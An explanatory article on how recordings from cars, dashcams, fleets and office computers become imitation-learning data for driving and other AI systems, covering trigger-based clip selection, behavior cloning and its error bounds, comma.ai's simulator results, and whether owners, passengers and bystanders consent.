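# Passive Behavioral Logging as AI Training Data: Consent, Ownership and Inherited Habits

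## What is passive behavioral logging, and who gets recorded?

Passive behavioral logging means recording what people do during their normal activities, without asking them to perform for the recording. Cars, dashcams, phones, wearables and office computers produce such records, mostly for purposes other than developing artificial intelligence. A motorist buys a dashcam to have evidence after a crash, and a dispatcher uses a truck's tracking unit to find the load. Since the mid-2010s, companies have also used these recordings to develop AI, including systems that learn to drive by copying human drivers.

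The word "passive" refers to the person being recorded, such as a driver who would have made the trip anyway. The device may be selective, for example saving a few seconds of video only when the driver brakes hard. By contrast, people make commissioned demonstrations because a company has hired or asked them to produce training data.

### A commuter and a hired driver

When a Tesla owner drives with the car's Data Sharing setting switched on, the car may send Tesla clips from its external cameras for "fleet learning", according to the company's *Customer Privacy Notice*. Each clip lasts at most 30 seconds, and Tesla states that it does not link the clips to the owner or the vehicle. The car sends video only in these short clips, but it may generate telemetry (readings such as speed) continuously, according to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*. In return, the owner can expect better self-driving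 software.

A hired driver is recorded under different terms. Tesla's June 2026 job advertisement for an *AI Safety Operator* describes an employee in Chicago who drives an engineering vehicle around a designated area for six to eight hours a day, starts and stops the recording devices, checks the quality of the data and writes a daily report on the drive. This person knows when the recorder is running and is paid for the work. The company can also give instructions, such as to repeat a difficult left turn ten times in the rain. The commuter gets no instructions, so the clips show however that person happened to drive that morning, including any impatient driving.

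Companies want the commuter's recordings largely because there are so many of them. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in an October 2025 talk that the fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, as Teslarati reported. Matching that daily total of about 4.4 million hours would take nearly 550,000 hired drivers working eight-hour shifts. Tesla trains on a selection of this, so the figure overstates the usable material, but a large pool makes selection possible. BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data* justifies recording from customer cars on the ground that they meet rare situations which test fleets and simulations can hardly reproduce.

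It makes little difference to a pedestrian at the crossing which of the two drivers goes by. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) covers company-owned cars that film the street and everyone on it. These cars are at least clearly marked. People who notice a BMW test vehicle recording them can ask its driver on the spot to delete the footage.

Some recordings fall between the two types. A delivery driver whose dashboard camera beeps at every glance toward a phone is doing ordinary work while being coached. When owners use FSD (Supervised), Tesla's driver assistance system, the software steers but they remain responsible for the car. A log of their trip therefore mostly shows the software's driving, with human driving only where they took over.

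### Learning by imitation

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them, used as an example to imitate. In driving, the situation might be the camera images, the car's speed and the planned route, and the action might be the steering angle and pedal position. A policy is the trained function that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Imitation learning means training a policy to act as the people in the demonstrations did.

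The simplest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which treats copying a person as an ordinary prediction problem. If *s* is a situation and *a* is the action the person took in it, training adjusts the policy π to bring π(*s*) as close as possible to *a*, on average, over all the recorded pairs. For example, if a driver brakes when approaching a yellow light and the policy would have accelerated, training corrects the policy toward braking. If the driver had accelerated, training would have corrected a policy that brakes toward accelerating. The procedure doesn't measure whether braking was the right choice, so a developer who cares about that has to add the judgment separately, for instance by choosing which drivers to copy.

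Many systems that learn from behavioral logs do not imitate anyone. When a network learns to find lane lines in a commuter's video, the commuter's driving affects only the camera's position on the road. The same clip could also be used to train a network to imitate the commuter's driving, so it is hard to tell from a description of the recording how a company uses it. Tesla describes fleet learning in its privacy notice as a way to recognize lane lines, street signs and traffic lights. In its *Article 39* dashboard, a dossier supporting regulatory approval in Europe, Tesla describes the core of FSD (Supervised) as a neural network whose learned behaviors "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans".

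### Where the recordings come from

Customer cars are the best-documented source. In April 2026, starting in Germany, BMW began collecting video from the exterior cameras of consenting customers' cars in four model lines, along with speed, steering angle and GPS position. Events such as emergency-braking warnings trigger recordings of up to 120 seconds, which BMW uses mainly to improve object detection and the assistance functions that depend on it. Rivian, an American electric-vehicle maker, has an aim closer to imitation. Its cars send selected driving episodes to a system designed to learn about human driving, and these episodes feed the company's Large Driving Model. The practice is also spreading among mass-market brands. Volkswagen Group announced in *Learning from Data* in 2024 that it would use sensor and image data from consenting customers' cars, and Eckardt reported an expansion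 to around 40 European countries in *Volkswagen Optimizes ADAS and AD With Data From Real Traffic Situations*.

Dashcam networks gather video from cars of every make. Nexar, an Israeli company, captures more than 100 million miles of driving a month, according to Nauto (2026). One of its products maps how people drive at particular places, such as where they change lanes before a turn, and self-driving cars can use it to fit in with local habits (Wessling, 2022, *Nexar behavior maps help autonomous vehicles learn driving habits*). Nexar has also trained a crash-prediction model called BADAS on video from private cars, commercial fleets and municipal monitoring systems, according to TechTime's *Nexar Challenges Mobileye and Tesla with an AI Model for Accident Prediction*.

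Commercial fleets also record the driver. Telematics systems collect and transmit a vehicle's location, speed, braking and other signals, and newer ones add cameras. Nauto, a Californian supplier with more than 1,000 fleet customers, points one camera at the road and another at the driver, and its software checks for phone use, tailgating and drowsiness. Nauto's founder, Stefan Heck, said in GamesBeat's *How Nauto and Nexar are focused on real-world driving intelligence* that the company licenses anonymized data to developers of autonomous driving and driver assistance, and that robotics companies are examining it as training data for robots.

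Phones record location and motion, which insurers use to estimate how a customer drives. Models trained on these logs mostly produce a score or a price. Smartwatches log movement and heart rate, from which software learns to recognize activities such as walking or sleeping. Camera glasses film the wearer's hands as they handle objects, which is close to the view a robot needs to learn manipulation. But much of the video that robot developers use comes from people recruited to wear a camera, so it is closer to commissioned demonstration than a commuter's clips are.

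Monitoring software on office computers can capture the screen, the mouse and the keyboard. Together, these records make an unusually complete demonstration because they show what was on the screen and which click or keystroke came next. AI agents that operate ordinary software learn from such logs, and Meta has turned to its own employees' computers for them.

### Whose interests differ

The driver wants a safe trip, and perhaps better software, but has reason to fear a record that an insurer or a manager could use against them. The driver often owns the car, but with a rental, a family car or a company van, the owner may control the settings while someone else produces the data. Tesla's policy allows it to share information with a driver's employer, a fleet operator or the vehicle's owner where local law permits.

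Passengers have no control over the car's data-sharing settings. If the owner opts in, a Tesla can send the company sound recordings of up to a minute, which may pick up anyone in the car. Bystanders, such as pedestrians and other drivers, are people recorded by a device they neither own nor operate. BMW defends recording them on the grounds that better emergency braking also protects pedestrians and cyclists. That is a real benefit, but they receive it whether or not they were recorded. Bystanders' behavior can also be training data, since a crash-prediction model has to learn how other people on the road move.

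Employers gain from fewer collisions, and Heck puts the saving at $1,000 per vehicle per year. The footage also gives managers a close view of each employee's working day. The data collector runs the devices and holds the recordings, and the developer trains a system on them; Tesla does both. Nexar and Nauto, which agreed to merge in July 2026, are collectors that supply other companies' developers, and they advertise themselves as independent because they build no vehicles. Such a collector earns more with each additional customer for the same recording, whereas a carmaker may prefer to keep its data from competitors.

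### From truck tracking to Tesla's fleet

Vehicle logging began as a way to manage trucks. Qualcomm introduced a satellite system called OmniTRACS in 1988, and that year the trucking firm Schneider National ordered it for 5,000 trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Boost for QUALCOMM*. By 2003, Qualcomm had shipped nearly 480,000 units to businesses in 39 countries (Qualcomm, 2003).

Insurers brought passive logging to private cars. In August 1998, the American insurer Progressive began testing Autograph in Houston, a policy that based premiums partly on when, where and how much customers drove (The Auto Channel, *Progressive Testing New Product in Texas*, 1999). The car sent its data to the company by GPS and cellular link, and hundreds of Texans signed up (Insurance Journal, 2000). The cost of in-car devices limited such programs until phones could replace them; Progressive announced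 a phone app in 2015 (Carrier Management, 2017). The Consumer Federation of America (2021) said these programs could reduce accidents but warned of unfair pricing, racial bias and abuse of personal information.

These logs recorded much of what the driver did but very little about the situation. A record of hard braking at 8:14 does not show the child who ran into the road, so a driving policy could learn almost nothing from it. Cameras added that context. *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) reports that when Tesla released its Autopilot driver assistance in October 2015, Elon Musk called each driver who used it an "expert trainer". According to the same article, the company was already training its algorithms on data from cars with automated steering engaged. In May 2017, Tesla asked owners to approve the collection of short video clips, according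 to Electrek's *Tesla updates data sharing policy to include collecting video*.

In a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles covering December 2016 through November 2017, Tesla said that hundreds of thousands of customer-owned cars were testing its technology in "shadow mode" during normal operation (quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International, February 2018). In shadow mode, driving software runs in the background while a person drives, so that Tesla can compare the software's choices with the driver's. When they differ, the car can save a snapshot with camera images, speed and location and send it to Tesla, according to *You Should Be Worried About Tesla's Trove of Private Vehicle Data* (Stumpf, 2022). Tesla claimed "billions of miles" of driving data from this fleet.

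Tesla had a motive to stress that number. Electrek noted that the company reported no autonomous test miles in California for 2017, while its competitors Waymo and GM Cruise reported hundreds of thousands. Tesla wrote only that it used the data to "develop" its system, which could mean testing alone. It was more explicit in its letter for 2019, which Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years* quotes. Tesla wrote that virtually all customers consented to shadow mode and that it later used the driving data it collected to train autonomous features.

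### Two separate questions

An insurer logs hard braking to identify drivers with the habit and charge them for it. If a developer uses the same trip for behavior cloning, the hard braking becomes an example for the model to reproduce. Training on these logs therefore raises the question of whether the recorded behavior is worth copying. It also raises the older surveillance question of whether the collection is fair to the people recorded, including whether they knew about it, whether they could refuse, and what else is done with the recordings.

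Whether people agreed to be recorded is a separate question from whether their behavior is worth copying. A fully informed driver may agree to share video of a commute that includes a rolling stop at every stop sign, and a careful driver may appear in a stranger's dashcam footage without ever learning of it. Hiring drivers helps with both problems, because they have agreed to the recording and will come to a full stop if told to, but the pedestrian in front of the car still hasn't agreed to be recorded.

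## How does a log of human behavior become training data?

A car records far more driving than its maker can store, so turning a log into training data begins with choosing which seconds to keep. The company then works out where the car went and what was around it, trains a network on the result and sends the network to the fleet in an update. Tesla has described most of these steps in talks and patents. The details about Tesla therefore depend largely on the company's own claims, and a patented design may not be in use.

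### Choosing which seconds to upload

Suppose a commuter in a Tesla sees a tire in the lane and steers around it. The cameras film the scene while other sensors log the car's speed, acceleration, braking and steering angle. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, said that the fleet produces more driving data than Tesla could store, so the video of the tire is useful only if something selects it. Engineers call a rule that selects such video a trigger.

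Some triggers respond to signals that the car already produces, such as hard braking, an emergency-braking warning or the driver taking over from the assistance software. Pictures of tires are harder to collect, because the car produces no such signal for a tire. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent filed in 2019, describes how an engineer can train a small classifier to recognize tires from perhaps a hundred or a thousand example images. The classifier works on the intermediate output of the network that the car already uses to interpret the road, which keeps it small enough to send to the fleet wirelessly and run alongside the existing software. It scores each new image, and the car uploads those that score above a threshold, such as 0.5, if the owner's settings allow it.

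The engineer can attach conditions, such as having a car send images of tunnels only at dawn and dusk, or at most once every 30 minutes. A car might store 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time. If enough cars detect an object on the same on-ramp, the server can request images from every car nearby, including those whose classifiers gave a low score, because an image of a half-hidden tire is also a useful example. According to Karpathy, a fleet could start gathering images of cobblestone roads within minutes of receiving a new classifier.

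The upload can include the steering angle, the braking and whether automated driving was on. These readings are only background for most of the patent's examples, which concern recognizing objects and places. But a model learning to imitate the commuter needs them, because they show how the car steered and braked near the tire and whether the commuter or the software was driving.

In shadow mode, a mismatch between the software and the driver can also trigger an upload. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) describes how Tesla used this to improve object detection. Over four months, the team developed more than 200 triggers, including disagreements between two cameras or between a camera and the radar. It then ran the new network silently in customers' cars and compared its output with the old network's output, the radar data and the driver's behavior.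 If the driver carries on without braking, for instance, an obstacle the network detected may not be there.

The team went through this loop seven times. According to NVIDIA, which supplied the chips for Tesla's training computer, the team ended up with about a million ten-second clips. It also had six billion labeled objects, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. A million clips of that length is less than 2,800 hours of video. At the rate Elluswamy claimed for 2025, the fleet drives that many hours in about a minute.

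The labels in that dataset were objects, but Tesla now selects clips for learning to drive in much the same way. Elluswamy listed small networks that look for particular scenarios, explicit triggers, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. He showed rare situations that triggers had caught during manual driving, and said they would be hard to stage.

But a mismatch doesn't show whether the commuter or the software was right. If the commuter brakes hard and the software would not have, the software may have missed the tire, or the commuter may have looked up late from a phone. The trigger would select the clip in either case.

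### Reconstructing and labeling the scene

Once a clip reaches the company, people or software must label what it shows. In Karpathy's design, people look through the uploads, discard the images without tires and mark the tires in the rest. This works for a few thousand images but not for millions of video clips. Tesla had its own labelers in the United States, but Elluswamy said they could not label enough data for the networks, according to CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021). Tesla therefore built a system that automatically labels clips combining video, GPS and motion-sensor readings.

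Automatic labeling works partly by using later frames of a clip to label earlier ones. A lane line that disappears around a bend in the first frame comes into view a few seconds later, when the car gets there. A Tesla patent, *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements*, by Bauch, Elluswamy and colleagues (2021), describes a system that works out the actual path of a lane line from a series of images covering, for example, 30 seconds. Speed and steering readings help place each image relative to the others. The system then attaches the full path to a single image from the series, and a network learns to predict the path from that image alone.

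The software can use the same hindsight to label the driver's actions. The rest of the clip shows which way the commuter went around the tire, how sharply the car turned and where it returned to the lane. The software can attach that path to the frame in which the tire first appeared. A person labeling the frame by hand doesn't have to imagine a good path, because the log contains the one the commuter drove.

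Before releasing a newly trained network, the developer needs to know whether it is better. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) described a car that got too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, so the person in the car intervened. Tesla replays the clip with newer software and checks whether the car now leaves more room. The driver's intervention becomes part of a permanent test. Elluswamy said Tesla ships its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles. Those vehicles then record the next round of clips.

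### Where the action comes from

Imitation requires a record of what the person did, and how hard that is to get depends on the device. It is easiest for a carmaker, because the car's own electronics carry the steering and pedal signals. Elluswamy described a network that takes in camera video, the planned route and the car's movements, and outputs the next steering and acceleration values. He estimated that 30 seconds of this input amount to about two billion tokens, or units of data, which the network has to reduce to two. The log of a manual drive already contains the driver's steering and acceleration at every moment, so nobody has to label them.

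A device without access to the car's controls has to infer the driver's inputs from the car's motion. comma.ai, the American company behind the open-source driver assistance software openpilot, describes one method in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025). The method first combines GPS with camera images to estimate the car's position and orientation at each moment. It then uses a vehicle model, a set of equations that predicts how the car will move after a given command, allowing for wind and delayed steering. Running the model backward gives the command that would have produced the observed motion. The action is therefore a turning curvature and an acceleration instead of a wheel angle and a pedal position.

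The same approach could turn ordinary dashcam video into demonstrations. It infers the driver's actions from the car's motion, which usually but not always reflects them. If the driver turns the wheel on ice and the car slides straight ahead, the inferred action is to drive straight. The approach also misses actions that don't affect the car's motion, such as holding a foot over the brake without pressing it.

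Screen recordings have a similar gap unless software also logs the clicks and keystrokes. A video of someone using a program or playing a game usually shows only the results of those inputs. An inverse dynamics model is a network that estimates which action the person took between two frames. If the pointer rests on a menu in one frame and the menu is open in the next, the person probably clicked. Inferring a past action is easier than deciding what to do next, because the model's input includes what happened afterward, which a policy doesn't have.

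Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea on a large scale in *Video PreTraining* (2022), using the building game Minecraft. They paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements, and trained an inverse dynamics model on those sessions. The model then filled in the missing actions in a much larger collection of online gameplay videos, and the team trained a policy on the labeled videos by behavior cloning. The small set of contractor sessions let them use videos by people who had never logged their keystrokes.

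The technique has since spread to driving. Goff and colleagues cite *Video PreTraining* as a precedent for giving a network access to later parts of a recording during training, and they use such a network to work out what a driver should do after a mistake. Demand for action labels is also growing in software. Elluswamy described "digital Optimus", a Tesla system that operates the mouse and keyboard based on what is on the screen, as another kind of robot.

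### What training minimizes

With situations and actions in hand, the developer can train a policy. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the behavior cloning objective as:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ), with the sum running from i = 1 to N

N is the number of recorded moments, sᵢ is the situation at moment i, and aᵢ is the action the person took. The policy π outputs an action, π(sᵢ), and the loss ℓ measures how much that action differs from aᵢ. Σ adds up the losses, and dividing by N gives the average, L. Training changes θ (theta), the adjustable numbers inside the network, to make L smaller.

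For steering, ℓ is typically the squared difference between the person's steering angle and the policy's. If the commuter turned the wheel 6 degrees to pass the tire and the policy outputs 2 degrees, the loss at that moment is 16. For a choice among separate options, such as which key to press, developers typically use cross-entropy, which is large when the policy gave a low probability to the option the person chose.

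The formula contains no term for danger. A 4-degree departure from the human's action counts the same on an empty road as it does next to a cyclist. Because L is an average, common situations dominate it. A policy could do well on a random sample of driving by handling quiet highways, even if it ignored tires in the road. Triggers change this by changing which situations enter the sample, which is one reason selection matters so much.

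Squared error works poorly when people solve the same problem differently. If half of all drivers pass a tire in the road on the left and half on the right, the single steering angle with the smallest average loss points the car straight at the tire. comma.ai's networks instead predict five candidate paths at once, so left and right can remain separate options.

A policy can also reach a low loss for the wrong reason. Cars mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a network that sees the car's recent movements can predict the driver's next action well by repeating the last one. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) summarizes earlier research which found that planners with this information do very well at predicting recorded driving but worse when they have to drive.

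Elluswamy argues that, despite these difficulties, copying people is easier than writing down what they want. For example, a car may do best to avoid a large puddle by crossing briefly into the oncoming lane if the road ahead is clear. A programmer would have to put numbers on the unpleasantness of the puddle and the risk of the other lane, then do the same for thousands of other small trade-offs. A driver makes this choice without thinking about it, and the log records the decision.

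### Why small errors can grow

A cloned driving policy learns from situations that human drivers got into, but its own errors can lead it into different ones. If it drifts half a meter toward the shoulder, the camera shows a view that appears rarely in the logs, because the human drivers mostly stayed in the lane. The policy has few examples of what to do from there, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes it further from the situations it learned from. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy's errors lead to is called covariate shift.

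Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much a policy's mistakes can add to its total cost. Let ε be the probability that the policy errs at any one step, measured in situations from the human's drives, and let T be the number of steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose ε = 0.001 and T = 600 (two minutes of driving at five decisions a second). If each mistake has a cost of 1 and doesn't affect later steps, the expected extra cost is Tε = 600 × 0.001 = 0.6.

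Now suppose that the policy never finds its way back after its first mistake. The probability of making at least one mistake in 600 steps is at most Tε, or 0.6. A mistake then costs at most 1 for every step of the drive, or 600 in total. Multiplying the two gives 0.6 × 600 = 360, and in general:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the human's. A policy that errs once in a thousand steps could thus spend more than half of a two-minute drive in trouble. Counting only the steps that remain after the mistake would roughly halve that estimate, but doubling the length of the drive would still quadruple the cost.

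The result is a worst case, and some problems are that bad. Driving errors are usually easier to correct, because a car that has drifted half a meter can steer back. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) accounts for this with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the policy's error rate is also ε in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5, for example, the bound for the two-minute drive is 3 instead of 360.

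The condition about the error rate is hard to meet because ordinary logs contain few of the situations a policy reaches after making mistakes. Ross and colleagues proposed collecting them deliberately, with a procedure called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The current policy runs, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the policy reaches, and the developer adds these pairs to the dataset and trains again. After enough rounds, the dataset covers the policy's typical mistakes and how to recover from them. In one of their tests, a policy learned to steer in a 3D racing game from a human player's corrections.

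A takeover gives a carmaker similar data without requiring an expert to be available. When FSD (Supervised) drifts toward a parked truck and the driver grabs the wheel, the log shows a person recovering from a situation that the software created. Karpathy's patent covers collecting data just after a driver switches automated driving off. This data is less complete than what DAgger requires, because the driver supplies no correct action for the seconds before they notice the software's mistake and take over.

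Later theory suggests that the quadratic growth can be avoided even without corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the total performance gap between a plain clone and the expert can grow in proportion to the length of the task if training uses the logarithmic loss, a close relative of cross-entropy. Their proof assumes an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a network that can represent that expert and uses the same rule at every step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the length-adjusted gap between the policy's and the expert's scores did not widen as the task got longer.

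Commuters do not always act the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues found that when experts vary like this, quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. They also accept that corrections probably help in practice, for reasons that existing theory explains poorly. The figure of 360 is therefore best read as a warning that a low error rate on recorded data does not guarantee good driving. Developers have to test whether a particular driving policy has this problem.

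### comma.ai's simulated recovery

comma.ai ran such a test. Goff and colleagues started with up to 400,000 one-minute segments of driving video, or nearly 6,700 hours, together with the car's position and orientation. They describe this only as real human driving data and do not say whose drives it came from, so it is unclear how much of it is passive behavioral logging.

The researchers trained one policy by plain behavior cloning on the recordings and two others in simulators built from the same kind of recordings, where mistakes were safe. The simpler simulator shifts the recorded picture to show how the road would look from slightly to the left or right. It works for displacements of up to about four meters, but other cars do not react to the policy, and reflections at night look wrong. The picture also becomes more distorted as the car moves away from the recorded path, and a policy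 can learn to infer its position from the distortions instead of the road. To prevent this, the researchers limited how much information the policy could extract from each image.

The more ambitious simulator is a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from previous images and the car's movement. Both simulators need a source of correct actions, since no human was driving when the simulated car drifted. A planning network therefore receives a one-second piece of the clip from a few seconds ahead, which shows where the human driver ended up. The network plots a human-like path to that point from wherever the policy has strayed, and this path becomes the label, even though the human never drove it.

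| Training method | Lane-centering tests passed | Lane-change tests passed | Average error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behavior cloning | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Shifted-picture simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World-model simulator | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The cloned policy was the best at predicting the recorded drives but the worst at driving. Rahmani and colleagues call the prediction test open loop and the driving test closed loop. Errors can build up only in the closed-loop test, where the policy's output affects its next input. Elluswamy warned of the same discrepancy at Tesla, saying that a network trained simply on a lot of drivers' data may look amazing in open-loop tests but not drive well.

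comma.ai also released both simulator-trained policies to a group of 500 openpilot users for about two months. Users had the system switched on for 48% of the distance they drove with one policy and 52% with the other, over more than 40,000 trips each. This shows that people found the policies usable, though it is not a measure of safety. The learned policies controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise control handled speed. The lane tests took place in a separate driving simulator and likewise covered only steering, so they say little about how well the method would teach a car when to brake.

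Tesla says it has also built a world simulator from the same data that trains its driving network. The driving network predicts an action from a situation, while the simulator predicts the next situation from a situation and an action. Elluswamy noted that the simulator's training data does not need to show good driving, because the simulator also has to reproduce unusual and dangerous events. A clip of someone cutting across two lanes may be a poor example for the driving network to copy but still be useful for training the simulator to predict what happens next. In these talks, Tesla relied mainly on selected videos and gave no figures comparable to comma.ai's.

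### Nexar's dashcam network

Nexar's products mostly don't require data on how the driver steered or used the pedals. Its maps of local driving habits need only the paths that many cars took through the same place, which GPS and video can supply. For a crash-prediction model such as BADAS, the useful label is whether a collision followed. A dashcam that saves video after a hard jolt makes clips of collisions much easier to find.

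To train a driving policy on this footage, a developer would first have to infer the driver's actions, much as comma.ai does. A customer that licenses the video could do this itself. A single forward-facing camera also misses things the driver could see, such as a car in the mirror that explains a sudden lane change, so the policy would have to learn to copy the driver's action from footage that doesn't show the reason for it. Most public information about Nexar's pipeline comes from the company and the trade press, and it is much less detailed than comma.ai's account of its own.

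### Other road users as demonstrators

A model can learn from the other drivers recorded in a car's log as well as from the person driving the car. While the commuter waits at a red light, the car's sensors record the paths of surrounding cars as they turn, merge and make way for pedestrians. Sonmez and colleagues tested whether a driving policy could also learn from these paths. An earlier system by Chen and Krähenbühl (2022) learned from all the vehicles that a car's sensors observed. The method from Sonmez and colleagues selects the drivers whose movements seem most informative.

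The researchers used nuPlan, a public dataset with 1,282 hours of driving in four cities, which lists the positions of the vehicles around the recording car. For each scene, they discarded vehicles that were out of view at any point, went more than 50 meters away or were off the road. They then added up how much each remaining vehicle changed direction and gave those that turned more a higher chance of being selected. They recalculated the whole scene from the selected vehicle's point of view, as if it had been the recording car. Then they trained a planner called PLUTO on the original and added examples together.

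They tested the planner on difficult simulated scenes and scored it from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, keeping a safe time gap, staying on the road, comfort and progress. The table gives the overall score without the other drivers, and the best and worst results from the settings they tried for including them.

| Recorded scenes used | Without other drivers | Best setting with them | Worst setting with them |
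|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.60 | 65.73 | 49.57 |
| 10,000 | 61.95 | 72.54 | 66.70 |
| 100,000 | 74.81 | 77.38 | 75.37 |

Other people's driving helped most when the researchers had a moderate amount of data. With 10,000 scenes, it raised the planner's score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 83.90 to 92.45 in the best setting. That was slightly better than the 91.23 the planner achieved with 100,000 scenes and without other drivers' data, though the overall score was still a little lower. With the smallest dataset, picking the other drivers at random made the planner considerably worse.

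The best setting differed between dataset sizes, so comparing only the best results overstates the method's benefit. With the same setting throughout (one added vehicle per scene and a moderate preference for vehicles that turn), the gains are 1.71, 10.22 and 2.57 points. The other vehicles in the test replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the planner, which makes it hard to judge maneuvers that depend on another driver giving way. In one of the researchers' examples, the original planner hesitates as a car merges from the right and then collides with it, while the new planner goes first and avoids the collision.

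A driver can therefore become a demonstrator by passing a car with sensors, whatever the settings in their own vehicle, and the developer ends up copying people it knows almost nothing about. Sonmez and colleagues assume that every selected vehicle provides a useful example, though they acknowledge that some of the drivers may be unsafe. They prefer vehicles that change direction, which favors drivers turning at an intersection but would also favor someone weaving through traffic.

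## Do drivers, passengers and bystanders agree to it?

A carmaker that wants video from a customer's car usually asks only the owner for permission. The recordings may also show a friend who borrowed the car, passengers and strangers on the street. Even the owner's permission means little if the company's request was confusing.

Consent is meaningful only if a person knows what they are agreeing to, agrees to that specific use, is free to refuse, and can change their mind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has written a detailed version of this standard for the carmaker General Motors (GM). The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires GM to tell customers what it wants to collect, why, who will receive it and how to withdraw consent, separately from its privacy policy and terms of use. Closing a pop-up does not count as consent, and each unrelated feature needs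 its own permission. GM also may not make a car work worse because a customer refuses, unless the affected feature technically requires the data. The order binds only GM, but it is useful for judging how other companies obtain consent.

### What a Tesla owner agrees to

By default, a Tesla processes its exterior camera images on board. The table shows which data can reach the company, according to Tesla's customer privacy notice as of July 2026.

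| Data | When Tesla receives it | Does Tesla link it to the car? |
|---|---|---|
| Exterior clips for fleet learning | Only if the owner turns on Data Sharing | No |
| Exterior clips of a collision or airbag deployment | Automatically | Yes |
| Cabin video and sound for improving features | Only if the owner turns on separate settings | No |
| Speed, braking and other vehicle data | By default, though some only after events such as a crash | Not by default, but it may after events such as emergency braking |
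| Dashcam and parked-car (Sentry Mode) video | Never | Not applicable |

The separate settings let an owner share views of the street without sharing their own face. Tesla also promises not to sell personal data. On these points, its practice is close to what the FTC demands of GM.

Tesla is less open about what the clips are for. In the notice, it mentions recognizing features of the road but not the imitation of human driving that it describes to European regulators. An owner who reads only the notice would have little reason to suspect that Tesla's software could learn to copy their steering and braking.

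Owners who read only Tesla's short summary, on the web page *Privacy*, miss some of the ways the company collects and shares data. There, Tesla promises never to share personal data without the owner's "permission or knowledge", and says that it shares information about owners only with their approval. In the full notice, Tesla reserves the right to share data with its insurance subsidiary, repair estimators and the authorities, in some cases without asking. The summary lists remote diagnostics, service and critical safety events as the three occasions for collecting data tied to a particular car. The full notice adds others, such as remote commands to unlock the car and records of software updates.

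Owners can refuse some kinds of data collection more freely than others. Tesla names no feature that stops working if the owner declines to share fleet-learning clips. Turning off road data collection may disable live traffic and some route planning. The owner can stop vehicle data collection altogether only by asking Tesla to deactivate the car's connectivity, which also ends wireless software updates and use of the phone app. Tesla warns that the car may then suffer "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability".

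The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation quoted an almost identical warning in *Tesla*, its privacy review from about 2023, and commented that this "doesn't feel like much of a choice". The criticism is fair for vehicle data, because a car needs a connection to receive updates but doesn't obviously need to send its speed and braking data in return. However, the warning doesn't apply to the Data Sharing settings, so an owner can refuse to share camera clips without risking the consequences it describes.

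An owner can turn off Data Sharing at any time, but that only stops new clips. Consent is hard to withdraw for clips already shared. If Tesla protects the owner's privacy by not linking clips to a car, as it promises, it cannot tell which stored clips came from that owner. The clips may also have trained a network already.

Tesla may not always rely on consent. In a table of purposes and legal grounds, the company bases its use of camera data on its contract with the owner and on its legitimate interests, a ground that needs no consent. Elsewhere in the notice, it promises not to receive fleet-learning clips without the owner's permission. An owner has to read both passages to understand that the permission covers those clips and not everything the cameras produce.

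BMW and Volkswagen also ask customers before collecting video to develop their systems, but customers who agree can end up sharing much more with one carmaker than with another. BMW's recordings can run four times as long as Tesla's fleet-learning clips and include the car's position.

### What Tesla tells robotaxi riders

Riders in Tesla's driverless taxis cannot change the car's settings the way an owner can. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, as of April 2026, the cabin camera and microphone are normally off until needed, for example when a rider calls for support. Colored indicators on the screen show when they are on. Riders can choose to share cabin video and sound through the app.

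Tesla does not mention in this notice needing a rider's permission for fleet-learning clips from the exterior cameras. The app settings it names are for the cabin camera and sound. This matters less for a rider than for a driver, because the software is driving and the exterior cameras mostly film other people. But a rider who presses the emergency stop button can trigger a recording that Tesla links to their account.

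Tesla collects more from people in its invitation-only early access program, recording exterior video, cabin video and sound by default for purposes that include product testing and research. It describes these terms as temporary. They also apply to participants' guests. As it does with customers' cars, Tesla makes the person who shares sound recordings responsible for confirming that the other occupants consent.

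### How GM got its customers to accept

The FTC's case against GM shows how a company can get customers to press "I accept" when they don't know what they are accepting. The case concerns the sale of location data and driving records, largely for insurance, not imitation learning. The FTC's *Complaint* details the allegations, which GM settled without admitting or denying them.

After a customer bought or leased a car, the dealership showed them three screens for enrolling in OnStar, GM's connected car service. The first displayed the terms and privacy statement. A customer who tried to decline got a warning that declining would deactivate "all services", including automatic crash response and emergency services. GM did not explain what else would stop working, or what data it would keep collecting.

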